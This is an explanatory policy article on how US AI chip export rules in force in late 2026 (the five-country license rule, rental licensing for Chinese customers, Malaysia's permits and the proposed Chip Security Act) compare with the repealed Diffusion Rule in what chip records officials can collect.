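In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but gave no date. A draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 came closest to a worldwide successor. According to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026), the draft would probably have governed global access to AI chips, and Commerce gave no reason for withdrawing it.

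Commerce had confirmed one idea behind it, which was that foreign companies wanting large quantities of chips would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. To apply that condition, officials would have needed to know who was buying and how much, so they would again have been able to see the largest orders. They would not have learned from a buyer's US investment where in a country such as India or Brazil it had installed its chips.

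### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the license requirement, writing that they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence. Without it, it is hard to tell why Thailand is on the list and India is not.

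In these five countries, the new requirement should give BIS better records of small purchases than the Diffusion Rule would have, because BIS has abolished the small-order exception. A Malaysian university's purchase of 50 H100s will generally require a license application that states the quantity, whereas the old rule would have required only a certificate without the quantity.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license in the five countries if the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report it. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, describes the reports as monthly, with the first due on December 1, 2026.

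Monthly reports would reach BIS much sooner than the Diffusion Rule's half-yearly ones. If Microsoft bought 10,000 B200s for a data center in Johor in January, BIS could learn of it within weeks, whereas under the old schedule it might not have found out until July. But the monthly reports would come from the seller, so they would not normally show that 300 of the chips had failed by summer or that Microsoft had moved 2,000 of them to another building in Malaysia. The old chip accounting covered both failures and moves because it came from the owner.

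### Records of rented chips

The same regulation also gives BIS its first routine information about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A data center in a third country could therefore serve a Chinese customer without telling BIS. Sellers now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s or 333 B200s) to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

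The threshold applies to a data center or a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as those that share resources and balance work among themselves, so a company could not stay under the limit simply by spreading a Chinese customer's work over four buildings on one network. The requirement also covers a later change of use. If a data center in Indonesia first serves local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, its owner or operator may have to apply, even if it took no part in the original export.

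Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license to continue. If most of them apply, BIS could have something close to a register of large Chinese rentals outside China, which the Diffusion Rule would not have produced. Some may instead end the contracts or risk continuing without a license. Morrison Foerster also thinks several of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals can be disputed, and an operator that disagrees with BIS might be slow to identify itself.

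A large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. It could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose expected leases in Malaysia have enough power for about 420,000 H100s. TikTok's recommendations run on the same kinds of chips that can train a language model. If an operator classifies all of this capacity as recommendation work, the chips may never appear in an application, and BIS would have to inspect usage records to check the classification.

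### Malaysia's own records

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit AI chips of US origin. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving any that were not already on the country's list of controlled goods. The records went to the Malaysian government and covered only chips due to leave or pass through the country.

Malaysia's permit rule created records of exports but not of imports. An honest dealer in Kuala Lumpur who sold 500 H100s to a customer in Jakarta would have created a Malaysian record of the sale, but a Malaysian company that imported 500 and kept them would not. Officials therefore could not work out how many chips ought to be in the country, and they had little to check against if a company that had imported thousands applied to export none.

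CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities still lacked proper records on chip customers in the country in December 2026 and were struggling to enforce the new rules, so a minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to identify the importers.

The US government may not have a complete list to give, since it has neither license applications nor customs declarations for most servers that went from Taiwan to ordinary Malaysian buyers before November 2026. Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best list. Applications under the November rule will improve the government's list, but they are normally confidential, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to share them. Singapore was still reviewing the new requirement in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls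 for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Bills to verify where chips are

Members of Congress have proposed asking for evidence of where chips are after delivery, which neither license applications nor sales reports provide. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Its first version would have allowed Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip sent abroad. No other proposal has come so close to a real inventory, and the Diffusion Rule had no similar record of individual chips.

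The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill's central requirement is a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a destination of concern (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require this mechanism on chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The duty would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at enactment.

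Commerce would choose the mechanism, and the choice would largely determine what the government learned:

- With location signals, a chip would answer messages from servers at known places, as in the ping test that BIS had suggested to data-center companies. Someone could run the test every day, but it would give an approximate position, not the name of the owner.
- With on-site audits or inventories, inspectors would count chips at the approved destination. They could find missing ones, but only on the days they came.
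- With company attestations, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists as another option, officials would have the owner's word.

Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that companies could anticipate the "periodic" audits the bill calls for. A data center that had sold 1,000 of its chips could borrow replacements for the week of the audit. Random visits would be harder to prepare for, but they would need more inspectors than BIS has had.

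The industry questions whether the more ambitious options would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Foster has an interest in the bill and said Nvidia never put this in writing. His account is weak evidence that a particular design is secure, but it makes it less likely that the basic idea is impossible.

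In early December 2026, the bill was still not law. Lawmakers have considered adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense authorization act, whose final text they expected to release that month. The March version would apply to chips sent abroad, and its deadline for Commerce is a year away. It would do little to locate the millions of H100s that owners already have, and it would not count those in the United States.

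### The 2025 rule and the arrangements of December 2026

The table compares the Diffusion Rule, assuming that BIS had enforced it, with the requirements now in force.

| Point of comparison | Diffusion Rule as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where a sale to an ordinary local company needs a license or an exception | All except the United States | Those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
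| Site-level data | Twice-yearly chip counts from approved companies, probably only for Tier 2 | Addresses in license files, and any reports that a particular deal requires |
| Company-wide inventory | Twice a year from each company with universal approval | No general requirement |
| US companies' purchases in Malaysia | Twice a year, from the company and some of its sellers | Monthly, from the seller |
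| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Customer lists from companies with national approval | License above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
| Public totals | Promised for each Tier 2 country | None |

There is a good case for the narrower arrangements where officials already know the risk. Malaysia and Singapore feature in the largest known allegations, and BIS will now receive applications for small orders there as well as large ones. The rental requirement addresses a way around the controls that the Diffusion Rule handled only weakly. In a negotiated deal like G42's, officials can ask for information that would be excessive to demand from every buyer in the world, and can hold back the next shipment if the company does not provide it. With 25 enforcement officials overseas, BIS could hardly have checked reports from 150 countries anyway, and a certificate from a Polish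 laboratory would have done little to help officials catch smugglers.

This works less well when the risk shifts to other countries. Malaysia was not on the list when much of the alleged smuggling through it took place. An intermediary that finds licenses for Malaysia too difficult to get can set up a company in India or the Philippines, where an ordinary buyer needs none. BIS can add countries to the list, but it must first learn of the problem from journalists, chip makers or customs data. A worldwide license requirement would have given BIS at least some record of the new company's orders from the start.

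Officials also cannot combine these records to calculate how many chips a company has in total, or what share is in any one country. Suppose a US cloud company has 70,000 H100s each in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and India, and many more in Germany and Virginia. Sellers report its new purchases in Malaysia every month, but those reports leave out the chips that arrived before November 2026. BIS has license applications for the Emirati chips and may also have later reports, under terms it has not published. It has no license records for the chips elsewhere.

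Even a total for Malaysia alone would become inaccurate as chips were resold abroad. If a Malaysian company received 4,000 H100s under a US license in January and sold 1,000 of them to an Indian company in June, the resale would not need a US license unless the terms of the original license required one. BIS would still count 4,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian trade ministry would hold the export permit for the 1,000 that had left.
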